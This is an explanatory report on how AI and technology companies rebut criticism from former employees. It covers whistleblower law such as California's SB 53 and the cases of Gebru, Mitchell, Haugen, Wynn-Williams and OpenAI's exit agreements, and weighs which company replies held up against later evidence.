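# How AI companies rebut and discredit criticism from former employees

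## What former employees can say and how companies can answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies keep private most of what they know about their systems, including how capable a model is before release, what its safety tests found, and which internal warnings managers overruled. Employees know some of this, and since 2020 some have left Google, Facebook (now Meta), OpenAI and Anthropic and publicly criticised their former employer over its handling of research, the weight it gave to safety when a product was due, or the contracts that kept their colleagues quiet. The companies have disputed the critics' facts, questioned their knowledge and motives, gone to court, changed the disputed policy, and sometimes agreed with the critics.

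Former employees' criticism matters because they have had access to information that outsiders lack. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, with only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they wrote, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. California has since required the largest developers to publish safety documents, but the developers mostly write these themselves (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

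The same access makes former employees hard to check. If a critic cannot publish the memo she relies on, readers have only her word against the company's. She also probably saw only part of what happened. An engineer may see a launch go ahead over a colleague's objection and never learn that someone answered the objection in a meeting the next day. Some former employees have a grievance because the company dismissed them or passed them over for promotion. Money can discourage criticism or encourage it, since a critic who still owns shares in the company loses if its value falls, while one who has joined a competitor may gain. A critic who gives up money to speak shows that her belief is sincere, though sincere beliefs are often wrong.

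### Contracts and shares

Almost everyone who joins a technology company signs a confidentiality clause, which forbids them to disclose the company's non-public information and usually still applies after they leave. A former employee bound by one can still call the company reckless and support the claim with public information, but cannot quote the internal documents that persuaded her.

A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids the signer to criticise the company, even with true or public information. Companies usually ask for one when an employee leaves, often in return for severance pay. If the agreement also requires the signer to keep its existence secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee is staying quiet because of the agreement or because they have no complaints.

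Equity often gives these clauses their force. Much of an AI researcher's pay comes as shares or share-like units earned in instalments over several years, and the part already earned is called vested equity. Most people expect to keep it when they leave, as they would keep last month's salary, so threatening to take it away is different from offering an extra payment. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

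Shares in a private company can also be hard to turn into cash. They don't trade on a stock exchange, so staff often wait for a tender offer, a sale the company arranges so that holders can cash out. The company generally sets the terms, which can include who may take part and how much each person may sell. A former employee with shares worth millions can therefore still depend on the goodwill of the company she is thinking of criticising. A stock-market listing removes most of that dependence once any initial ban on selling ends.

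### What the Right to Warn signatories asked for

Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously, including all four who then worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while still employed at one of the companies. The signatories said that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. Whistleblower laws did not solve this problem, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal. Some signatories also feared retaliation.

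Hilton and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. To make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by holding up vested economic benefits.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To let current and former staff raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
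4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The request about publishing confidential information is the contentious one. A company can fairly object that each employee would judge when a process has "failed", and that publishing details of a dangerous system or its security can do harm. The signatories partly addressed these objections by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists.

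### What US law protects in late 2026

No single American law protects everyone who reports wrongdoing at work. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that private-sector protections generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing and tend not to cover warnings about AI safety.

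One federal rule directly restricts silencing contracts. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The text in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, current to June 2026, makes an exception for some agreements covering a lawyer's work for a client. The SEC has used the rule to reach settlements with five companies in 2023 over employment agreements or practices, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Scrutiny of Employment Agreements and Policies*. An employee who thinks the company has lied to investors about a model can go to the SEC whatever she has signed. The rule does not protect her if she only thinks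 the model is dangerous, and it never covers a conversation with a journalist.

California law adds two protections, both limited to disclosures about illegal conduct. Its general whistleblower statute protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to the authorities or to someone with power over them at work. Under another state law, SB 331, a non-disparagement term in an employment contract must state that it does not stop the signer from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, according to the law firm Kronick (2021).

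SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, protects some staff who report serious dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share its contents with officers and directors every quarter.

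SB 53's protections have large gaps. The law defines a "catastrophic" risk as one of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a few specified types, such as a model evading its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify, that contractors have no protection even though AI companies use them for safety testing, and that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 (an employee can also sue for damages). The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain superiors and colleagues inside the company, but not to the public. Its definition of a covered employee doesn't mention people who have already left, so it is uncertain whether the law protects someone who speaks up six months after resigning.

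SB 53 provides much of the anonymous channel that the 2024 letter asked for, but none of the freedom to speak publicly. It has also added little to the public record so far, because employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law and the attorney general's yearly anonymised summaries don't begin until 2027.

Other jurisdictions are making slow progress. Illinois passed a similar act in July 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the act's anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries as an advance on California, although SB 53 already requires all of these. New York's law on frontier AI has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general employment law protects reports of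 danger to public safety. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law. The bill was still pending in August 2026, and efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

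SB 53 also limits what a company may say in reply to a critic. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk, unless it spoke reasonably and in good faith. The penalty for larger companies can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. LawAI observes that employees who report such a statement to the authorities are legally protected, so they can now correct their employer's public account, though only to officials. The provision gives companies a reason to be careful with specific denials. It restrains vague statements much less, because they are hard to prove false, and it does not restrain remarks about a critic's career at all.

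### Kinds of reply

Suppose a former engineer at an AI company says the company released a chatbot in May before the safety team had finished testing it. The company's press office can answer in four basic ways.

| Kind of reply | What it consists of | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply on the facts | A statement that a specific claim is false or incomplete | "The team completed its last test on 2 May, eight days before release." |
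| Reply about the person | An answer about the critic's seniority, access, conduct or motives, and not about the claim | "He worked on billing and never saw the test results." |
| Reassurance | A general statement of commitment to safety that neither confirms nor denies the claim | "Safety comes first in everything we build." |
| Concession | An acceptance of all or part of the criticism | "Two tests were still running at release, and we should have waited." |

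A company's statement often mixes several kinds of answer, so even one paragraph may need to be read clause by clause. Companies can also respond by changing the policy in dispute. This concedes something, whatever the press office says, although the change may come too late to help the people who complained. Other companies take legal action, which allows their lawyers to serve subpoenas, or legal demands for documents or testimony, on people outside the lawsuit, including critics. The company also faces risks in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Its internal emails may become public, and its executives may have to answer questions under oath about matters they had previously addressed only through a spokesperson.

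### Testing a reply

Judging a company's reply requires knowing exactly what the critic claimed, what the company denied, and what later evidence bears on that denial. The strongest evidence is a document written at the time, testimony under oath, a court ruling, or a later event that would have gone differently if the denial were true. Another former employee's account helps only if that person saw the matter firsthand, and another statement from the same press office doesn't help at all.

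A reply has held up if later evidence supported it, as when a dated log shows that the imaginary company finished testing on 2 May. If the log shows tests running until 20 May, the evidence has contradicted the reply. If no log ever appears, the reply remains untested, however plausible it sounds. These verdicts apply only to a particular denial, not to anyone's general honesty. The engineer could be wrong about the date but right that managers had pressed the team to hurry.

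A company's reply can also be true but irrelevant. Suppose a former engineer says the company released a model halfway through its safety tests, and the company answers that every model it releases goes through safety testing. Both statements may be true. Replies about the person are often irrelevant too. If the engineer's only ground is that he saw the test log, it matters that he worked on billing, since he may not have had access to the log. It hardly matters if he is quoting an email from the head of testing, because the email's content is the same whoever passes it on. Facts about a critic therefore matter to the extent that the claim rests on the critic's own word. Similarly, a grudge is a reason to look for a second source, but it has no bearing on the date recorded in a log.

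Dismissals are the hardest cases to settle. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower law, report that the company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The order of events could reflect either retaliation or an unrelated misconduct case. An outsider would need the investigation file to tell which, and OpenAI may not be free to publish it.

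A company that accuses a former employee may have legal reasons not to publish its evidence. Personnel records are private, and California's constitutional right to privacy binds private companies as well as the state. The records usually name complainants and witnesses, who may have been promised confidentiality. The company also risks a defamation suit if it makes an accusation it cannot prove, and if lawyers ran the investigation, publishing part of their work can forfeit legal privilege over the rest. Withholding evidence is therefore only a weak sign that the company has none, but it does not support the accusation either, and the company's reply remains untested.

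A lawsuit can force both sides to produce evidence. Under SB 53, a covered employee must first show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Many such disputes never reach court because the parties settle confidentially or the employment contract requires private arbitration.

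## Google on Timnit Gebru and Facebook on Frances Haugen

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in December 2020 involved both an argument about research and a contested dismissal. It is easier to judge than most such disputes because several of the emails became public within days.

Gebru was a computer scientist known for showing that facial recognition systems made more mistakes on women with darker skin. She and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, a group of about 12. In September 2020, Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began a paper on large language models, the systems that later became the basis of chatbots. Google already used one, called BERT, in its search engine. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" surveyed existing research and contained no new experiments. It warned about the energy used in training, biases in training data too large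 for anyone to check, and readers mistaking fluent output for understanding.

### The order to withdraw the paper

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that senior people at Google knew about the paper early. In October, Gebru mentioned it to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Gebru and her co-authors cleared Google's internal approval process and submitted the paper to a conference on fairness in computing, according to a timeline in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (Bender, 2022). They also sent it to more than 30 people for comment.

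In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive two levels above Gebru, called her to a meeting at short notice and told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had a document listing the paper's faults, but Kacholia had told him to read it to Gebru rather than send it. By Gebru's account and her notes from the time, the anonymous reviewers complained that the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak, and they proposed no specific edits. She wrote a six-page answer asking how she could revise the paper.

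On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave after taking time to settle her team. In the second, sent to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab, she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices".

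Kacholia refused the deal the next day. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, and she added that parts of the mailing-list message were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. The following morning Dean told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and that Google accepted "her decision to resign". Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed his email and Gebru's mailing-list message in full.

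### Did she resign?

Dean had some basis for using the word. Gebru had said in writing that she would leave if Google rejected her conditions, and his summary of those conditions roughly matches hers. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes tweets in which she said she had offered to "work on a last date" after her holiday and had not yet resigned. SouthGATV's *Google rethinks how it handles 'sensitive' employee exits* reported that she also said nobody at Google had explicitly told her she was fired.

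But Google chose when Gebru left, and Kacholia cited her conduct as a reason for hurrying. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) reports that Google later said it had "accepted and expedited" a resignation. Vice reported that Bengio knew of no resignation, and that California law treats workers as fired if they give notice with a date and the employer ends the job immediately. That rule doesn't fit Gebru's case exactly, because she had offered to agree on a date but had not named one. Still, Kacholia's email contradicts the impression that Gebru simply decided to go, since it ended her employment at once after she had made a conditional offer to leave later.

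Dean also described Gebru's second email inaccurately. He told staff that she had urged them to stop work on "critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). She wrote that colleagues should stop writing documents, because nobody held leaders accountable for the results, and should look for ways to pressure those leaders, including from outside. She was dismissive of some of Google's diversity efforts, but she was asking for a change of tactics.

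### Did the paper fall short?

Dean said Google rejected the paper because Gebru and her co-authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and because the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

The complaint about timing was true, but Google seems to have enforced the rule loosely. According to internal review figures in a letter published by Gebru's colleagues and reported by Vice, most approvals came just before a paper's deadline, and 41% came after it. Dean acknowledged that someone had approved Gebru's paper for submission. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review.

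The complaint about the paper's scholarship was partly right. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) described a draft with 128 references, including several on shrinking models, cutting their computing costs and measuring their biases. The draft therefore did not ignore efficiency, but Dean may have been right that it neglected work on reducing bias, as distinct from measuring it.

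Dean had a better case on one number. In February 2021 he told staff that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to a recording described in BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). The paper cited a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that an automated search for a better model design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published in April 2021 by David Patterson, Dean and other researchers, calculated that this estimate was 88 times too high. Google had run the search on much smaller models than Strubell's team assumed, and on more efficient hardware. Dean's objection to the figure therefore held up, although the corrected figure depended on Google's own records and came out months after Gebru had left. The published version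 of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) kept the 284 tonnes and also discussed several efforts to reduce and report energy use.

An error like that is normally a reason to revise a paper. Gebru had asked how to revise hers, and Bender said she was open to adding references. The conference accepted the paper on 22 December. According to Bender's timeline, the main reviewers finished before the story reached the press, so the publicity probably did not sway them. Acceptance shows that the paper met the conference's standard, which may differ from Google's, but Dean had told staff that Google aimed for its internal review to rival that of peer-reviewed journals.

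Google still refused to let its employees put their names on the paper. According to the published acknowledgements, the paper had seven authors, and an employer required some of them to remove their names. Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with "The Aether" as her affiliation.

Gebru believed that Google was suppressing criticism of a profitable technology. Some evidence supports this, though most of it concerns other papers. The Reuters investigation that Insurance Journal carried found that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" in 2020 and had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. One manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide real challenges. In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained to hundreds of colleagues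 that company lawyers had changed "dangers" to "risks" in a paper of his and removed references to Google's technology. Google replied that it had corrected inaccurate uses of legal terms. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through the sensitive-topics review, and Simonite could not establish who decided to block it, or why.

### What Google conceded

Within days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff that the company must "accept responsibility" for the fact that a prominent Black woman had "left Google unhappily". Gebru pointed out, as the Columbia Journalism Review noted, that he had apologised for how things turned out and not for what Google had done to her. Nearly 2,700 employees eventually signed a letter supporting her.

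Google finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's exit on 19 February 2021 but did not publish its findings, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Dean said the company should have handled the situation "with more sensitivity". Google also announced that it would count progress on workforce diversity in top executives' performance reviews, which partly addressed Gebru's complaint that leaders faced no consequences. Dean told a staff meeting that the sensitive-topics review of research "is and was confusing", and another executive promised a new procedure by mid-year under which most papers would need no extra vetting.

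These were concessions about process. Google still said that Gebru had resigned, and the new rules did not clearly give researchers more freedom. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

### Why Google said it dismissed Mitchell

Mitchell had publicly blamed racism and sexism for Gebru's dismissal. On 20 January 2021, Google said in a statement published by Fortune (2021) that it had locked an account because its systems detected that the user had "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts". Google fired Mitchell on 19 February, the day it closed the Gebru inquiry. It cited several violations of its conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead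 of its A.I. ethics research group*).

Mitchell said she had used automated software to scan emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Simonite's sources inside Google gave a partly similar account, describing a script that retrieved Mitchell's own notes on such incidents from her work account. BusinessLIVE reported that Google had fired Mitchell for moving files outside the company, and quoted her explanation that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity".

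Google's claim that Mitchell extracted data is well supported, but the company has never shown what was in the files or how it treated other employees who did something similar. Its treatment of other employees matters more, because an employer can enforce a real rule selectively against a critic. Google's description of the data is therefore untested, and so is its implication that her criticism had nothing to do with the decision to dismiss her. The files' contents have no bearing on whether Mitchell was right about how Google treated Gebru. OpenAI later gave similar reasons for some of its own dismissals.

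### Facebook's statement about Haugen

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents. *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September, including several on Instagram's effects on teenagers. On 5 October she testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee.

Facebook began to question Haugen's standing while she was still testifying. Its spokesman Andy Stone tweeted that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had "no direct knowledge of the topic from her work at Facebook", according to Popular Science's *The Facebook whistleblower's Congressional hearing was a 'big tobacco moment' for tech*. Minutes after the hearing, Lena Pietsch, Facebook's director of policy communications, issued a longer statement that made four points about Haugen (quoted in Good Morning America,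 2021).

| Facebook's point | Was it true? | How much did it matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She worked there for less than two years | Yes: she joined in 2019 and left in May 2021 | Little for documents that other employees wrote; more for her view of the company's culture |
| She had no direct reports | Haugen did not dispute it | Very little: an employee can read a study without managing anyone |
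| She never attended a decision meeting with top executives | Haugen did not dispute it | A good deal for claims about executives' motives, but not for what researchers had told them |
| She testified more than six times that she had not worked on "the subject matter in question" | Largely true of teenagers and Instagram, but too broad for the whole hearing | Little where she relied on documents |

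The last point was vague because senators had asked about several subjects. Haugen had worked on political misinformation and counter-espionage and spoke about both from experience. She relied for her testimony about teenagers on documents by Facebook's researchers, which the company did not claim were fake.

Haugen's limited access did weaken one part of her testimony, the claim that Facebook's leaders repeatedly put profit ahead of safety. A document can show that researchers warned of a harm and that managers declined a proposed fix, but the managers may have had reasons that nobody wrote down. Someone who had attended the meetings would be a better witness to those reasons.

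Samidh Chakrabarti, who had founded Facebook's civic integrity team and left the month before, responded in a tweet quoted by Vice. He wrote that he had spent more than six years at the company, managed many people and led decision meetings with top executives, and that he considered Haugen's views on regulation, research transparency and oversight valid for debate. He supported her policy arguments without confirming her facts, but he had all the credentials that Pietsch had faulted her for lacking. The argument from short tenure was made again in 2026, against Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic.

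### Had journalists misread the research?

Facebook also disputed Haugen's claims on the facts. CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"* contains the company's detailed responses. To the charge that its products divided people, Facebook answered that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed, and was falling in some countries where internet use had risen. That is a relevant objection to blaming Facebook for the whole trend, but it leaves open whether Facebook made polarisation worse. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote a 1,300-word statement saying that several of the claims "don't make any sense", according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. He asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would pay for so much of it, but Haugen's complaint was about what Facebook did with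 the results.

Facebook's strongest reply was that critics were reading the documents selectively. The best-known slide, from 2019, had the heading "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, pointed out in September 2021 that the figure covered only girls who had already reported body image problems. Of those, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse, 22% said it made them feel better, and about 45% said it made no difference. On the other 11 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

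The company raised a similar objection to a study of suicidal thoughts. Its researchers had surveyed about 2,500 teenagers in the United States and Britain and studied another 40 in depth. Among the teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 6% of the Americans and 13% of the British traced them to Instagram. Facebook answered that these teenagers made up about 1% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 25 people.

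Both corrections held up, and people who quoted "one in three teen girls" without the qualification were wrong. The *Journal*, however, had given the correct base for the suicide figures. And 1% is not obviously reassuring for a product with tens of millions of teenage users, although there were too few answers to extrapolate from. The study also relied on teenagers' beliefs about where their own thoughts came from, which cannot establish cause. It therefore supported the claim that Facebook's researchers had found warning signs about a minority of vulnerable users and reported them internally, which is narrower than what some of the company's critics claimed.

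Facebook published two of the slide decks with its own annotations, but not the survey responses behind them. Haugen asked in her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen*, for outside researchers to have full access to the company's data, because "only Facebook gets to look under the hood". That access would have been the best way to prove a charge of selective reading.

### What the courts added

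More senior witnesses came forward later, including Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook who had returned as a consultant. On the day Haugen testified, he had emailed Zuckerberg and other executives to warn them about harm to teenagers. In November 2023, he told the Senate about an internal survey of roughly 238,000 Instagram users, in which 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. The sample was far larger than the one Facebook had called too small, and the question was about a recent event, which teenagers can report more reliably than the causes of their moods.

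By then Facebook had renamed itself Meta, and dozens of states and many families and school districts had sued it. A plaintiffs' filing made public in November 2025 described a 2020 project in which Meta asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. Those who did reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs said Meta ended the project and buried the result. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of picking quotations to suit their case. The objection has some force, since participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better. The same filing cited sworn testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, that Instagram would suspend an account for prostitution and sexual solicitation only at its 17th violation.

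Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that it had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used their products since childhood. It awarded $6 million in total and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility. Meta rejected both verdicts and said it would appeal the one in New Mexico.

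The New Mexico verdict is more relevant to Haugen than the Los Angeles one, because her central charge was that Facebook's public statements contradicted its own research. The New Mexico jurors were not ruling on her testimony, and much of their evidence came from a state investigation and from documents she never had. The Los Angeles case concerned harm to one person, so it is weak evidence about the average teenager. Even so, Pietsch's points about Haugen's career have become less relevant with each new source, because the case against Meta no longer depends on her.

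### Meta's reply to Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta criticized Sarah Wynn-Williams personally and took legal action against her when she published *Careless People* in March 2025, a memoir of her years as a director of global public policy at Facebook. She accused executives of sexual harassment and of working hard to please the Chinese government, including by developing censorship tools. Meta said it had fired her in 2017 for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that an investigation at the time had found her harassment allegations misleading and unfounded. It called the book a mix of old, previously reported claims and false accusations about its executives.

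The description was accurate for part of the China material. *The New York Times* had reported in 2016 that Facebook was developing a censorship tool, and Meta said it had decided not to go ahead with its China plans. But an old claim can still be true, and Meta largely conceded that it had explored the idea. Meta has not published its harassment investigation, so outsiders cannot check either account. Her performance at work could matter there, because much depends on her word, but it has little bearing on what Facebook built for China.

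Meta also went to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Wynn-Williams had signed a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement, and the day after the book came out, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and to stop disparaging Meta. He found only that Meta would probably succeed in showing that she had broken her contract, which she could have done with true statements. Stone nevertheless said the ruling showed that the "false and defamatory" book should never have been published.

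The order did not bind Wynn-Williams's publisher, which kept selling her book, and the book became a bestseller. She testified to a Senate subcommittee about Facebook and China in April 2025, and Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". In September the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 each time she broke the agreement. Meta could publicly call her claims false throughout, while she risked paying damages if she answered.

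## OpenAI's exit agreements and what its leaders said they knew

In her severance agreement with Meta, Wynn-Williams promised not to criticise the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI got departing staff to make the same promise by threatening to take away equity they had already earned. Few outsiders knew, because OpenAI's agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed.

OpenAI's exit terms became public in the week that its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned. On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that she had seen the exit agreement. It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

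After the article appeared, OpenAI sent a statement saying it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to OpenAI told Piper that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and that it should never have been there. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he added. He said the company had been fixing its standard exit paperwork for about a month, and he invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him. In a message to staff that was leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that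 "the team did catch this ~month ago".

On 22 May Vox published a second report by Piper, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Altman and Kwon had signed some of them.

### How the terms worked

OpenAI employees hold equity as share-like units, which a holding company manages. The holding company's incorporation documents required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A release is normally a promise not to sue over past events. OpenAI's version also contained the lifelong non-disparagement clause and a promise to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever", as quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024). Employees could therefore know for years that they would have to sign a release, but learn only when leaving that it would bar them from criticising the company.

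OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the company's separation letter allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. A second employee, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

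When one departing employee refused the first agreement and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him it could cancel his equity and instead told him it could prevent him from selling it. The company warned in the new documents that if he didn't sign, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI could make someone's equity almost worthless to them by excluding them from every tender offer, and still truthfully say it had taken nothing.

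Another clause let OpenAI buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value", according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Staff had told the tax authorities that each grant was worth $0 when they received it, and some asked whether OpenAI could now take their units for nothing. The value declared on the day of a grant need not set the price of a buyback years later, and OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

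Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024, putting at risk nearly $2 million of equity, about 85% of his family's net worth. If OpenAI had cancelled the equity, he would have lost all of it. If it had let him keep the equity but barred him from tender offers, he would have had no way to turn it into cash until OpenAI listed on a stock exchange or lifted the bar. He believed at the time that he had given the money up.

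Some of this discretion was ordinary. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally give themselves a lot of freedom in how they repurchase equity. OpenAI was unusual in using such powers to stop people criticising it.

### Nobody lost equity

OpenAI's first claim, that it never took anyone's vested equity, appears to be true. Kokotajlo kept his units, and no former employee has publicly shown that the claim is false, though most have been free to say so since late May 2024.

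OpenAI's claim that it had not canceled anyone's equity also didn't rebut Piper's report that it had threatened to. Vox reported that most former employees gave in to the pressure. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who later signed the *Right to Warn* letter, wrote that he had signed his exit agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). If nearly everyone signed, OpenAI had little occasion to carry out the threat.

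A contract normally binds people only if each side gives the other something. Departing staff promised their silence, and OpenAI let them keep equity they already had. If Altman was right that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", it's hard to see what the staff received in return, and a court might have refused to enforce the agreements. Nobody seems to have tested this, perhaps because losing the case could have cost a former employee millions.

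### Who knew

Three sets of documents bear on what OpenAI's leaders knew. Vox gives a date only for the incorporation documents.

| Document | Who signed it | Relevant terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorporation documents of the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Altman, whose name is on all three signature lines | People who left lost vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. The company could also cut a dismissed employee's vested units to zero and decide who took part in tender offers. |
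| Separation letter to departing staff | Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people | Staff had to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". |
| Exit agreement with the lifelong non-disparagement clause | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | The employee promised silence and kept equity that had already vested. |

A signature proves that someone approved a document and had the chance to read it, but not that they read it or remembered one clause a year later. Chief executives sign long legal documents that lawyers prepare, and incorporation papers are among the most likely to go unread.

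Altman's denial, "I did not know this was happening," is also ambiguous. He could have meant that he didn't know the provision existed, or that he didn't know staff were using it to make people sign. His signature is evidence against the first reading, since several passages in the documents dealt with taking back equity. It is much weaker evidence against the second. The clauses Vox described made equity depend on a general release, and someone who read only those clauses could have assumed the release was an ordinary promise not to sue.

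Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem, but he did not explain how the clauses got there. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's statements contradicted his signature. Altman's denial is untested, although his signature makes the broad version of it harder to believe. Emails between him and the lawyers who drafted the clauses could settle the matter, as could questioning him under oath.

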